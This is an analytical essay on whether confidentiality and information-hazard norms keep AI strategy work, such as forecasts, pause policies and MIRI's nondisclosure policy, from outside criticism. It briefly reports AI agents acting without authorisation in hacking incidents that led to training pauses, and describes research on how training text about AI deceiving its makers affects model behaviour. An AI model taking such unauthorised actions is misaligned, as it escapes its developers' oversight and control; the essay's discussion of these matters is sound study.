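# How confidentiality and information-hazard norms shield AI strategy work from outside scrutiny

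## What AI strategy work is and how outsiders check it

AI strategy work is reasoning about which goals, actors, policies and sequences of action would make the arrival of advanced AI go well. Advanced AI here usually means systems that match or beat human experts at nearly all intellectual work. The people who do this reasoning work at a few nonprofit research groups, at the companies that build the most capable models, and among the funders and officials who deal with both. They publish some of it, but the rest stays in internal memos, shared drafts and conversation. Some authors fear that their ideas would do harm if they spread, some employers keep their plans private, and private documents are easier to write than public ones.

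One question in published AI strategy work is when advanced AI will arrive, because a research programme that needs fifteen years will not help if advanced AI is five years away. In April 2025 a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, released *AI 2027*, a scenario that described month by month how AI might overtake human ability within about three years. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* later explained how the group members' estimates had moved. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would match top human experts by the end of 2030. Eli Lifland, who had worked on the same forecasts, gave even odds that it would do so by the start of 2035.

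Another question is whether to slow AI development, and who should do it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that worked for years on AI safety theory, thinks the present course will probably end in catastrophe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out a research agenda for MIRI's governance team. It describes four ways governments might respond, including a US national project that races for control of the technology, and argues that states should build the capacity to halt dangerous AI work. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, takes a more moderate position. Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, reported the company's view of June 2026 that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing development. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have both paused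 some training amid concern about AI agents acting without authorisation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), though a pause of several weeks after an incident is a smaller step than a policy of slowing development.

Some strategy work concerns what a leading company should do with its lead. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) considers a company two to nine months ahead of its rivals and recommends that it spend those months making sure its systems do what people intend. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers a lead of one to twelve months and assumes the company will lean towards pressing on and will accept a large risk to win. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises that if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic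 risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic has also published an essay urging American policymakers to lock in a large lead over China by 2028, partly through tighter controls on computing power. Anthropic's two positions are hard to reconcile if the nearest rival is Chinese, because each month of delay would shorten the lead it wants to enlarge.

### How it differs from safety research and risk reports

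Technical alignment researchers study how to make an AI system do what its developers intend, and they can test their answers on actual models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on technical remedies for the first two. Much of AI strategy work begins with structural risks, which come from the way many people and organisations interact.

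A risk report, which is narrower still, is a company's account of the dangers of its own models at a given date. Anthropic promises one every three to six months, covering what the models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. The company may redact passages from the public version.

AI strategy work overlaps with company policy and technical research. If Anthropic defends going ahead on the ground that rivals impose similar risks anyway, its policy requires a comparison with those rivals, which is strategy work. Technical plans also rest on strategic assumptions. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* listed eight conditions on which Google's April 2025 safety plan depends, and the plan would fail if any one of them were false. If, for illustration, each condition had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that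 all eight held would be 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. An outsider could make that objection only because Google had published the plan. The distinction between strategy and research still matters, because most documented cases of secrecy concern research or risk reports, and applying their lessons to strategy requires a further argument.

### Why argument is the main test

Many technical safety claims can be tested quickly. Anthropic pays outsiders to try to break the filters that stop its models from helping with weapons, and they soon expose a bad filter. A strategy can't be tested this way. Suppose a company keeps building AI because it thinks a pause would only give the lead to a more careless competitor. Five years without a disaster would be equally consistent with the company being right and with it being wrong but lucky, because no one can observe what would have happened if it had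 paused.

Anthropic's change of mind shows how long a disputed strategy can stand. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy committed it to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic adopted the first version of the policy in September 2023 and dropped the commitment in February 2026. Karnofsky (2026), who helped write the new policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company that pauses alone gives close competitors an opening, and that a company still in the race is more credible when it proposes a draw. The change came mostly from new judgements about the political climate and about whether Anthropic could reach the security standards it had set itself, and no single event had refuted the old commitment.

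Readers disputed this at length under the post. One said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly presented the commitment as binding. Another argued that the leading companies help create political will for a pause by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky's case is strongest against a promise to stop regardless of what others do and weaker on what Anthropic should say to governments, and experiments won't settle either question.

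Forecasts are the easiest part of strategy to score, but even they take a long time to score. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) compared *AI 2027* with events sixteen months after its release and found that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined. By then the scenario had already had more than a year to influence people.

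So outsiders have to rely mostly on argument to check strategy work, and argument is a weak test. It is useful for finding contradictions, bad arithmetic and forgotten alternatives, but much less useful for deciding which of two coherent judgements is right.

### The steps of outside checking

Argument works as a test only if the author writes the reasoning down, someone independent reads it and objects, the author has to answer, and other people can see whether the answer holds. The timing forecast behind *AI 2027* went through every one of these steps in public within a few months.

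It came with a written method and the code that ran it, so readers could correct the date it gave instead of only disbelieving it. Writing also helps writers check their own reasoning. This is a more limited check than outside review, but unwritten reasoning doesn't get even that. Karnofsky reports that drafting Anthropic's case for one set of safeguards required gathering information from across the company and showed more clearly where the biggest weaknesses were.

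Outside scrutiny means criticism by people whom the authors have not chosen and who do not depend on them. *AI 2027* had hundreds of invited reviewers, according to its authors, though some saw only parts of the text. After publication, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal spent spare time going through the code for its timing model and found serious problems. Even a large number of invited reviewers can miss a flaw in a supporting appendix, because they often share the authors' assumptions and may have been asked about something else, such as whether the story is plausible.

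Titotal's main objection concerned the shape of a curve. The model drew on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. (A commenter from inside METR, in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described its aim as being independent and boring, and explaining more than persuading.) METR estimates how long a task an AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. One of the model's two growth curves, to which the authors gave a little under half the weight, assumed that each doubling of this length would take 10 per cent less time than the doubling before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

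4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches infinity in under four years, wherever it starts. On this curve, even an AI that can do only a nanosecond of human work today would pass any threshold by then. Titotal granted that such a curve might work as an approximation over a short period, but found little evidence for choosing it over other curves and no allowance for uncertainty about the 10 per cent figure.

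If nobody objects to published work, readers can't tell whether it has withstood criticism or never faced any. Objecting also takes a lot of effort. Titotal's critique, for example, was almost as long as the document it criticised.

Lifland and Kokotajlo answered in public. They withdrew one of their arguments for accelerating growth, agreed that a graph they had circulated did not show a typical run of the model, and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. But they said it was still a serious possibility that AI would outperform human programmers by 2027, and they defended using judgement where data are lacking. Only the attention of readers obliged them to reply, and without that pressure an author can leave an objection unanswered. The same pressure led Anthropic to make a smaller correction. Readers of its new policy noticed that a threshold about AI doubling the rate of progress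 could refer either to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. Within about five weeks Anthropic had rewritten the passage to make clear that it meant capabilities.

In the last step, the audience judges the exchange. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* reviewed it, welcomed the substance of the critique, and judged that titotal's demand for a close fit with past data went too far in several places. Anyone who doubted that judgment could check the code. When someone raises an objection and gets an answer in private, the author decides whether the answer was good enough, and the next person with the same doubt never learns that someone has already raised it.

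Lifland's median date for AI at the level of top experts moved from 2031 to 2033 that July. In the AI Futures Project's record, Lifland attributes the move partly to corrections to the model. It is unclear how much of it is due to titotal's criticism. In the August 2026 update, Lifland still adds some time for undiscovered mistakes, but less than before, because the newer model has had more testing. This is about as well as outside checking can go, and the subject helped, because equations and code give a critic much more to check than a memo on whether a company should slow down.

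### Three motives for withholding

When an author doesn't publish their reasoning, independent readers can't check it. Authors do this for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

One motive for keeping AI strategy work confidential is that some of its reasoning may pose an information hazard, a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Any remedy for the lack of outside scrutiny then has to limit who can read the dangerous material, for instance by showing the text to a few trusted reviewers or by publishing a version without the harmful passage. Delaying publication may not help, since the information can remain dangerous.

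A company may also withhold work to protect a trade secret, or because a contract or an export rule forbids disclosure. Commercial secrets usually lose their value with time, so the company can sometimes publish the work later. It can also let an outsider review unpublished material confidentially and publish conclusions, but not everything they saw. Legislators can also decide that the public's interest in disclosure outweighs the company's interest in secrecy, which is easier to decide about a trade secret than about information that could help someone cause harm.

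The remaining motive for withholding work is convenience or reputation. The draft is rough, the author does not want to spend a month defending it, or the author expects people to misread it. The last concern is reasonable, since the AI Futures Project lists newspaper articles that treated *AI 2027* as a confident prediction for 2027, or compared the old most likely year with a later median as if the two were the same measure. But none of these reasons calls for secrecy or a confidential reviewer, because the draft could simply go online. Employers and funders could reward people for posting unfinished work, and readers could learn to treat a draft as a draft.

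The motives for secrecy mix in practice, and an outsider can seldom tell how much each one matters. Danger is the most respectable motive, so someone with a weak argument has a reason to call it hazardous, perhaps sincerely. Anthropic lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy among its grounds for redacting a risk report, and says the list is incomplete. It also asks external reviewers of those reports to state publicly whether they agree with the reasons given, so someone outside the company examines the motive. That rule doesn't cover an internal memo on whether to slow down, so a reader who is told such a memo is too sensitive to share has only the company's word for why.

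## The argument that strategy reasoning can be dangerous to publish

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* to cover risks from true information that has spread or might spread. He set aside false information, which also does harm, because many of its dangers are obvious. He did not try to estimate how common or serious information hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. The paper catalogues ways harm could happen but leaves open how often secrecy is the right response.

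Bostrom sorts the hazards partly by how the information is communicated. The most familiar type is the data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. AI strategy work seldom contains such data, and four less obvious types matter more to it.

An idea hazard exists when a general idea is dangerous even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared physicist needs. In AI strategy, the idea might be that a country a few months ahead in AI could use its lead to disarm its rivals. A government that had treated AI as an ordinary industry might start a crash programme after reading that, even if the author gave no hint of how to disarm a rival.

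An attention hazard comes from drawing notice to an idea, including one that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search through a huge number of options, and a list of the best ones saves that effort. Suppose a think tank ranks the weakest points in a proposed treaty on AI chips. A smuggler would find the ranking useful even if specialists already knew every weakness on it, and better analysis would make it more useful.

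A template hazard comes from an example that others copy. Bostrom mentions bad role models and rivals who imitate how a successful firm organises itself. If a respected AI company published its reasons for carrying on despite a high risk of catastrophe, a less careful company could adopt those reasons without the precautions.

A signalling hazard comes from what a statement reveals about the person who makes it. Bostrom observes that serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, which leaves it without the people best able to study it. In AI strategy, a researcher who drafts a plan for halting AI development may lose the trust of the companies whose cooperation the plan needs. But a signalling hazard often threatens only the author. A student who hopes to advise governments may understandably keep quiet about unpopular views on AI, but a risk to reputation can't justify as much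 secrecy as a risk of catastrophe can.

Withholding an idea can itself create an attention hazard. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the idea is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### What a published plan gives away

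In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether openness would be good for the world in the long run and found that the answer depends on the kind of openness.

Bostrom's main worry was about source code and scientific results. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leading developers end up closer together, and a leader in a close race can't pause without risking its lead. Bostrom imagines a safety measure that takes six months to design and test once the rest of the AI works. A team with a year's lead could take the six months and stay ahead, but a team with a month's lead would be overtaken by a less careful one. The same problem arises if the safety measure makes the AI a hundred times slower.

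He came close to the opposite conclusion about plans and goals. He thinks openness about values, goals and governance is generally welcome, because it helps projects whose aims many people share. It may also build trust, and rivals who expect to benefit from each other's success have less reason to cut corners on safety. He sees openness about capabilities and expected progress as more mixed, because it helps governments and the public prepare but might intensify the race.

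Bostrom also gives a reason to want outside critics. Developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether their AI works but much less on whether it is safe, so they can fool themselves more easily about safety. Strategists get even less feedback, so if Bostrom is right about safety, outsiders should be at least as useful to them.

Nick Bostrom, who wrote the standard catalogue of information hazards, wants outsiders to supervise the plans of AI projects, provided that a project can be open about some things without revealing much about others. The argument for withholding strategy is largely that this condition does not hold.

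Publishing a strategy may be dangerous because justifying one action over another often means disclosing facts. In a 2019 dispute on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter argued that strategy implies details. For example, a plan that stresses biosecurity reveals that its authors think biology is riskier than other sciences. The commenter's other example was the Space Shuttle. The United States said the shuttle would save money, but the figures obviously didn't support that. In the commenter's account, Soviet planners assumed the Americans had a secret use for it and built a copy to be ready when the secret came out. If there had been a secret use, the planners might have found it by asking what the Americans knew that they did not.

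The shuttle example is good evidence that rivals search plans for hidden facts, but weaker evidence for secrecy, because everyone could see the shuttle and lacked only a convincing reason for it. An AI company that withholds its memos still buys chips, hires people and lobbies governments, and its rivals can draw conclusions from that. Without the memos, those conclusions may be wrong and expensive, as the Soviet planners' were.

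Some plans stop working once the other side has read them. Suppose several governments agree to inspect data centres for a banned kind of AI training, and an internal memo says inspectors will visit only sites above a certain power consumption. Anyone who read the memo and wanted to cheat would use several smaller sites. Bostrom calls this an enemy hazard, in which information makes an opponent stronger. He also describes commitment hazards, in which information makes a threat or promise less believable, and suggests that the superpowers may have kept their intentions vague during the Cold War partly for this reason. A state might similarly hope to deter a reckless AI project abroad by keeping its response uncertain. It would lose some of that deterrence if its own analysts published a paper showing that it would back down.

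Publication might also speed up the race to develop AI. If a government reads that serious people expect AI to decide the balance of power, it may conclude that it must not come second and spend more on AI. If its rivals respond in kind, no government may have six months to spare for safety work. This could happen without malice on anyone's part, even if the paper was meant to warn against racing.

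These points make a strong case for withholding both contingency plans against a particular opponent and forecasts that rest on unpublished technical insights. They do much less to justify secrecy about whether a company would achieve anything by pausing alone. Karnofsky argued that question in public when he defended Anthropic's new policy, without having to describe any technique for building more capable AI.

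### Two disputes from 2019

People working on AI strategy were already arguing about publication in 2019. Convergence, a small organisation that studies threats to humanity's survival, had published a post that called for more strategy research and encouraged researchers to share their insights unless these posed information hazards. In a comment, Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to such discussions, asked whether people outside the existing private conversations should start a public one. He thought they probably should, if hazards and resources allowed, since groups working in different ways have different blind spots.

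The researcher Jan Kulveit disagreed. In a comment in *All of Jan Kulveit's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that public strategy probably does more harm than good, because "if it is good, it will run into infohazards", and if it is bad, it will create confusion. He expected prudent funders to stay away from a parallel public discussion.

Siebe Rozendal, who co-wrote the post, called this a very strong claim and offered two counterexamples. One was Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent. The other was *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which is about why well-meaning people acting alone do risky things too often. Rozendal thought both were good strategy research and that the world was better off with them public. Kulveit answered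 that neither came from a public discussion. He said a private process could produce good public results, but a good public process would always run into information hazards.

That answer is a significant concession, because it means that finished strategy papers can be safe to publish and only the deliberation behind them needs to stay private. Readers can still criticize a finished paper, but they can't see which options the authors rejected or what objections came up along the way.

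Kulveit's original argument also overlooks that publication lets outsiders correct bad strategy, which misleads people even when it stays private. Authors often can't tell whether their strategy is good until a critic has examined it, as the *AI 2027* forecasters discovered.

Another commenter under the post thought attention hazards were the most likely way for strategy research to increase risk, and so wouldn't discuss the details in public. This may have been prudent, but it left other readers with nothing to examine. David Kristoffersson, also an author of the post, was more open in replying to Kulveit about a planned meeting on AI strategy. He said that he and others attending paid careful attention to possible harms, and that people needed to work out what to discuss rather than stop talking.

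The Space Shuttle example came from a dispute about forecasts. The dispute began with an essay about an AI organisation that expected advanced AI within about twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret, because they might help others to build it sooner. A colleague of the essay's author called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it. The author mostly suspected self-deception, encouraged by the extra money that projects tend to attract when they promise results soon.

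A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, defended some secrecy. The year before, MIRI had decided to keep its results internal by default, partly for fear of speeding up AI. The employee gave the example of a researcher who expects advanced AI soon because technologies X and Y would fit together neatly. Saying so publicly could prompt someone to combine them, which would bring advanced AI sooner. The employee admitted that a researcher who stays silent may not learn that others have already tried the combination and found that it fails, but argued that private discussion would reveal some of those failures.

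A reply suggested a compromise in which forecasters would publish their probabilities, say roughly what share of their reasoning was secret, and explain the rest, such as comparisons with other technologies. The reply also listed the harms of poor public discussion: safety researchers who are wrong about timing do less relevant work, many people repeat the same analysis, groups find it harder to coordinate, and other AI scientists have less reason to take the field seriously. Finally, it argued that predictions about the future are usually wrong, and that a wrong idea about X and Y is not much use to a rival. The MIRI employee mostly agreed, especially with this last point.

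Other participants argued about trust. One thought that technical details of a dangerous technology might have to stay secret but that strategy should be public, because much of the danger comes from people with bad strategic beliefs. Another responded with an imaginary researcher, Alice, who has found something dangerous and can't explain the danger without revealing what she found. If everyone assumes the worst of Alice, they punish her for being right and careful. The defender of openness replied that Alice could argue from historical cases, or show the material to Carol, whom both sides trust, and who could then report how dangerous it is.

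Events since then have supported the short forecasts more than the essay's doubts about them, but that doesn't show that the reasons had to be secret. By 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland were giving even odds for dates well within those twenty years, and they had published their methods for anyone to check.

### Weighing a single decision to publish

The two sides in these disputes disagreed partly about sizes: how much a critic would help, and how much an enemy would gain. A simple formula keeps those quantities apart. Let q be the chance that outside review corrects a decision, and V the value of the correction. Let k be the chance that the information spreads anyway, and H the harm it does if it spreads. Then

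net value of publishing = qV − (1 − k)H.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that q = 0.1, V = 50 and k = 0.7. The expected benefit of review is 0.1 × 50 = 5. The information has a 70 per cent chance of getting out whatever the author does, so publication adds only 30 per cent of the harm, H. The author should therefore publish if H is below about 17. The net value is 5 − 3 = +2 when H is 10, and 5 − 12 = −7 when H is 40.

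If k rises from 0.7 to 0.95, even the more dangerous text is worth publishing, with a net value of 5 − 2 = +3. An author who expects rivals to have the same idea within months therefore has little reason to hide it. But attention hazards make k easy to overestimate. A fact can be on a public website for years without reaching anyone who would misuse it, so k has to measure the chance that the wrong people notice the fact, not just the chance that they could look it up.

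The benefit is uncertain too, since q is close to zero for a document that nobody bothers to criticise. q and H also tend to move in opposite directions. An argument that probably contains a mistake gives a critic more to correct and, as noted in the reply about X and Y, usually gives an enemy less to use. Overconfident authors therefore lean towards secrecy, because they underestimate how much a critic would help them and overestimate how much their ideas would help anyone else. This can happen even when they don't want to exaggerate the hazard, though some may want to.

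### When several people know the same thing

The formula assumes that one person decides, but often several people or groups have the same information and any of them can release it. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case from the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They argued that nuclear secrecy let a small elite set policy without proper public scrutiny, and that ending this was worth the risk of helping more countries get the bomb.

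In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, every person wants what is best for everyone, but each sees the value of a release with some random error. Suppose that the true value is −1, so the release would do harm, and that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A judge releases the information whenever their own estimate is above zero, which happens when their error is greater than +1. The chance of that is about 16 per cent. With five independent judges, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42 per cent. So the chance that at least one releases it is

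1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58 per cent.

This is the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic of the five decides for everyone, even though none of them is selfish and they are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

The judges could reduce the curse by comparing notes, but if the information is hazardous, sharing it with one another may be the step in dispute. Bostrom and colleagues show that each judge can also correct for the curse alone, by requiring a higher estimated value before releasing the information. If the true values of possible releases are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each judge's best threshold is 0.54 when there are two judges and 1 when there are four.

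The correction can prevent most harmful releases while blocking few beneficial ones. With four judges and a true value of −1, raising the threshold for release from zero to 1 cuts the chance of a harmful release from about 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the true value is +1, at least one of the four judges still releases the information 94 per cent of the time.

When publication needs everyone's consent, the same mathematics implies too much secrecy. Suppose the true value of a release is +1 and any of the five can veto it. Each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so 58 per cent of such releases are blocked. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem with the sign reversed, and give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example. In their model, someone with a veto should use it only when their estimate of the value is well below zero.

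Which version applies to AI strategy depends on whether one party can publish alone or can block publication. If several groups reach a dangerous idea independently, the curse applies in its original form, because any of them can publish it. But a common precaution is to ask colleagues before publishing and to hold back if anyone objects, which gives each colleague a veto. An organisation also creates vetoes when it requires managers, lawyers and security staff to all approve a document. Such rules guard against an overoptimistic author, but they let the most pessimistic reader decide. By the same arithmetic, a simple majority vote among the five would go wrong only about 3 per cent of the time in either case.

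All these figures are for judges whose errors are independent. Five colleagues who share the same assumptions will tend to make the same mistakes, and in the extreme case they are equivalent to one judge with a 16 per cent chance of error. The curse is therefore less severe in a close-knit field, but asking more colleagues there also protects less than it seems to.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, or to block alone, until the excess of bad decisions disappears. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't support this, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues' own concession on the point. Their clearest example of harm is Thomas Austin, who brought rabbits to Australia in 1859, which had nothing to do with publishing. They say only that it is perhaps too soon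 to judge the hydrogen bomb article. The model gives an author good reason to give weight to the fact that others have held back, but no reason to think that most AI strategy work has a negative value to begin with.

### Text about AI as training data

Bostrom's information hazards concern human readers, but companies now train AI models on much of what people write online, including discussions of how AI might deceive its makers or seize power. Some researchers worry that a model trained on many such accounts will behave like the AI they describe. In Bostrom's terms this is closest to a template hazard, because the text supplies an example to imitate.

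Researchers tested the idea in 2025 and 2026 by changing the documents that models learned from. Some experiments altered pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models tended to behave worse in later tests if they had received extra documents about AI misbehaviour, and better if the extra documents were about well-behaved AI. The later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant reduced these effects but did not always remove them.

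These results show that the mechanism is real, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a single strategy paper. The researchers added such documents in bulk, but one essay is a tiny part of the text a large model learns from. Novelists have also been writing about rogue machines for a century, so for the general idea that AI might turn on people, k is already close to 1.

Even where the concern is justified, authors don't have to hide the text from human critics. They can mark it as unsuitable for training, and companies can filter it out of their training data. This works only if companies respect the mark, and a trained model could still find the page by searching the web.

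## MIRI's nondisclosed-by-default policy and what came of it

The MIRI employee who defended secrecy in the 2019 dispute was defending a written policy. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had announced on 22 November 2018 that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed by default". A result would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety (Soares, 2018). Computer scientists normally publish unless they have a reason not to.

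According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, no other organisation in the field had gone this far. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would give the field data on its consequences. MIRI has since supplied some of that data by reporting on its progress, money and staff, though it is only one case.

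The policy mainly covered technical research. Most modern AI learns by gradient descent, which adjusts a huge set of numbers in small steps to improve the system's performance, and the finished system is hard to understand. In 2017 MIRI had begun looking for different foundations for AI that would be as widely applicable but produce systems people could inspect and direct towards a chosen goal. Staff wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. Soares called the purpose of the research "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

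The decision to bet on this research was strategic, and Soares published part of the argument for it. He thought that advanced AI was likely to cause a catastrophe, that most people worried about this were already working on outreach, and that conceptual breakthroughs often come from small groups. Outsiders could dispute these claims, but they couldn't judge whether the new ideas were the best use of MIRI's people and money without being able to examine them. Soares acknowledged this, writing that he was trying to convey what he believed, "but not necessarily why".

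### Danger and convenience among the reasons

Soares gave five reasons for the policy, and the first three were about convenience. MIRI was in a hurry. It saw little use in sharing half-formed ideas, which Soares compared to the laboratory notebooks of Michael Faraday, the physicist whose findings James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. It also expected researchers to make faster progress if they didn't have to write explanations or justify their intuitions to a wide audience. These are good reasons not to write papers, but much weaker reasons to refuse to show rough notes to an outsider who asks.

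The fourth reason included the fear of helping someone build dangerous AI. Soares thought it very hard to know in advance whether MIRI's discoveries would carry that risk. They might be like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. This makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't make the computer any faster, and he thought MIRI should spread discoveries of that sort as widely as possible. But they might be like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph but helped researchers find the methods that can. Discoveries like that might bring dangerous AI sooner. Given this uncertainty, he favoured delaying disclosure, possibly for a very long time.

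He also admitted that this danger would be smaller if advanced AI were close, because other people would have less time to turn MIRI's ideas into something powerful. He didn't want a policy that was safe only in that case. Developers have since built today's models by continuing to use gradient descent, so the danger was probably smaller than MIRI feared, though nobody could have been sure of that in 2018.

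Soares combined this fear with the observation that many MIRI researchers shied away from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and so avoided a large area where the best ideas might lie. Researchers said they thought more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. The fifth reason was therefore that researchers could share an idea with colleagues first and assess its dangers only before a wider release. Soares said this had helped even when the fears turned out to be silly.

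The evidence that privacy helped researchers think more freely came from their own accounts, including Soares's. Soares didn't compare the results of closed and open work. Even if the effect is real, it is mainly a reason for privacy while people are thinking. A group could keep its retreat closed and still show the results to an outside mathematician six months later.

### The costs MIRI expected

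Soares also listed five costs. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, do less to speed up the work of others, and get less scientific feedback from outside. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the research deserved support, and keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships. He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment and wasn't very worried about the loss to other researchers, but he wrote that the remaining costs "will probably be paid in full". MIRI therefore knowingly accepted less outside feedback, believing that faster research would more than make up for it.

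Readers raised some of the same problems in the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a post linking to the announcement. One found the argument about focus convincing but thought the policy was very bad for building the field. A student planning a dissertation on limiting what AI systems do said it would be frustrating to spend years duplicating something MIRI already knew. Another commenter pointed out that future recruits learn the subject by reading MIRI's work, and suggested putting rough scraps online once someone was confident they were safe, which would have dealt with Soares's complaint about how long papers take to write.

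The policy also led MIRI to stop registering public predictions of its research progress, because it couldn't tell what it would disclose in the year ahead. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's longer-running mathematical research, had publicly predicted how much progress that research would make in 2018 in each of five areas. MIRI's review of that year printed his scores for the published results beside the predictions. Two areas matched and three fell short, including one where Garrabrant had predicted "modest" progress and found only "limited" progress. MIRI warned that the scores didn't measure its progress as a whole, because more of the work had stayed private than he had expected. The forecasts weren't about the new programme, but they were one of the few ways for an outsider to compare what MIRI expected with what it achieved.

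### From steady progress to failure

For two years, outsiders learned about the new programme mainly from MIRI's own summaries. In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress steady and significant, but significantly slower than it would have liked. In its next fundraiser post, MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as saying that progress had been slower than expected but that he had a sense of "steady progress". His example was noticing that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems. He was disappointed to have spent so long clearing up his own confusion, but expected exciting results "reasonably soon".

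A year later Soares had given up on the project. In its December 2020 update, MIRI (2020) quoted him as saying that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. The slow pace was part of the reason for stopping, since he thought the field was working to a deadline.

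Many MIRI staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and a few tried to rescue the research. Others moved to different experiments or left. MIRI said that most of its other research was also private, and that its published work was unrepresentative of the whole.

MIRI retreated from its 2017 programme after many of its researchers moved to the countryside in small groups during the pandemic. It reported that they got feedback faster there, ran more experiments on the questions that mattered most, and changed direction more often as a result. It called the retreat from the programme the biggest of these changes. This suggests that MIRI could have reached its verdict sooner if people had tested the central ideas more often. It doesn't show that outsiders would have helped, because the faster feedback came from colleagues.

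### How donors judged work they could not read

When a research group publishes nothing, donors can usually take that as a bad sign. A secrecy policy removes most of the information from the silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor starts out thinking a project has a 30 per cent chance of going well. At an open institute, perhaps 20 per cent of successful projects and 90 per cent of failing ones would publish nothing important in two years. After two years of silence, the chance that the project is going well is

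(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 9 per cent.

At a secretive institute, 90 per cent of successful projects might be silent, along with all the failing ones. The same calculation then gives a 0.27 ÷ 0.97, or about 28 per cent, chance that a silent project is successful, so the donor learns almost nothing from the silence.

In December 2018, a donor who wrote a long annual review of AI safety groups struggled to judge MIRI's secrecy. The reviewer thought MIRI might need it, but might instead have produced nothing worth publishing, enjoy believing that it had exciting secrets, or be hiding something bad. Giving on trust could support charlatans, but refusing to give would encourage researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for money. The reviewer suggested that large donors might read the private research and vouch for it to everyone else, but knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

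The reviewer had donated to MIRI for many years but stopped because of its lack of disclosure, and made the same decision the next year. When MIRI later announced that the programme had failed, the reviewer's opinion of MIRI hardly changed, because the reviewer had never given it much credit for the secret research. By giving no credit for secret work, the donor avoided funding a failure but would also have missed a success.

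Other small donors had the same difficulty. MIRI's 2019 winter fundraiser raised $601,120, short of its $1 million goal and down from $947,000 the year before. In *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), MIRI said that several donors had objected to the policy or felt unable to judge its work without more published research. It also listed other possible causes, such as low cryptocurrency prices, a change in American tax law and fewer offers to match donations, and said it didn't know how much each had mattered. Its fundraisers had always depended heavily on a few large gifts, and this time no one gave more than $100,000.

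Large funders more than made up the difference. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a major American grantmaker, recommended a grant to MIRI of $7,703,750. It said that its view of the basic pros and cons was much the same as in earlier write-ups, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements, as with a grant in 2019. This is a reasonable way to decide under uncertainty, and committee members may have known things about MIRI that the public didn't. But a smaller donor can't tell from a combined figure whether anyone had read the private research or how much weight they gave it.

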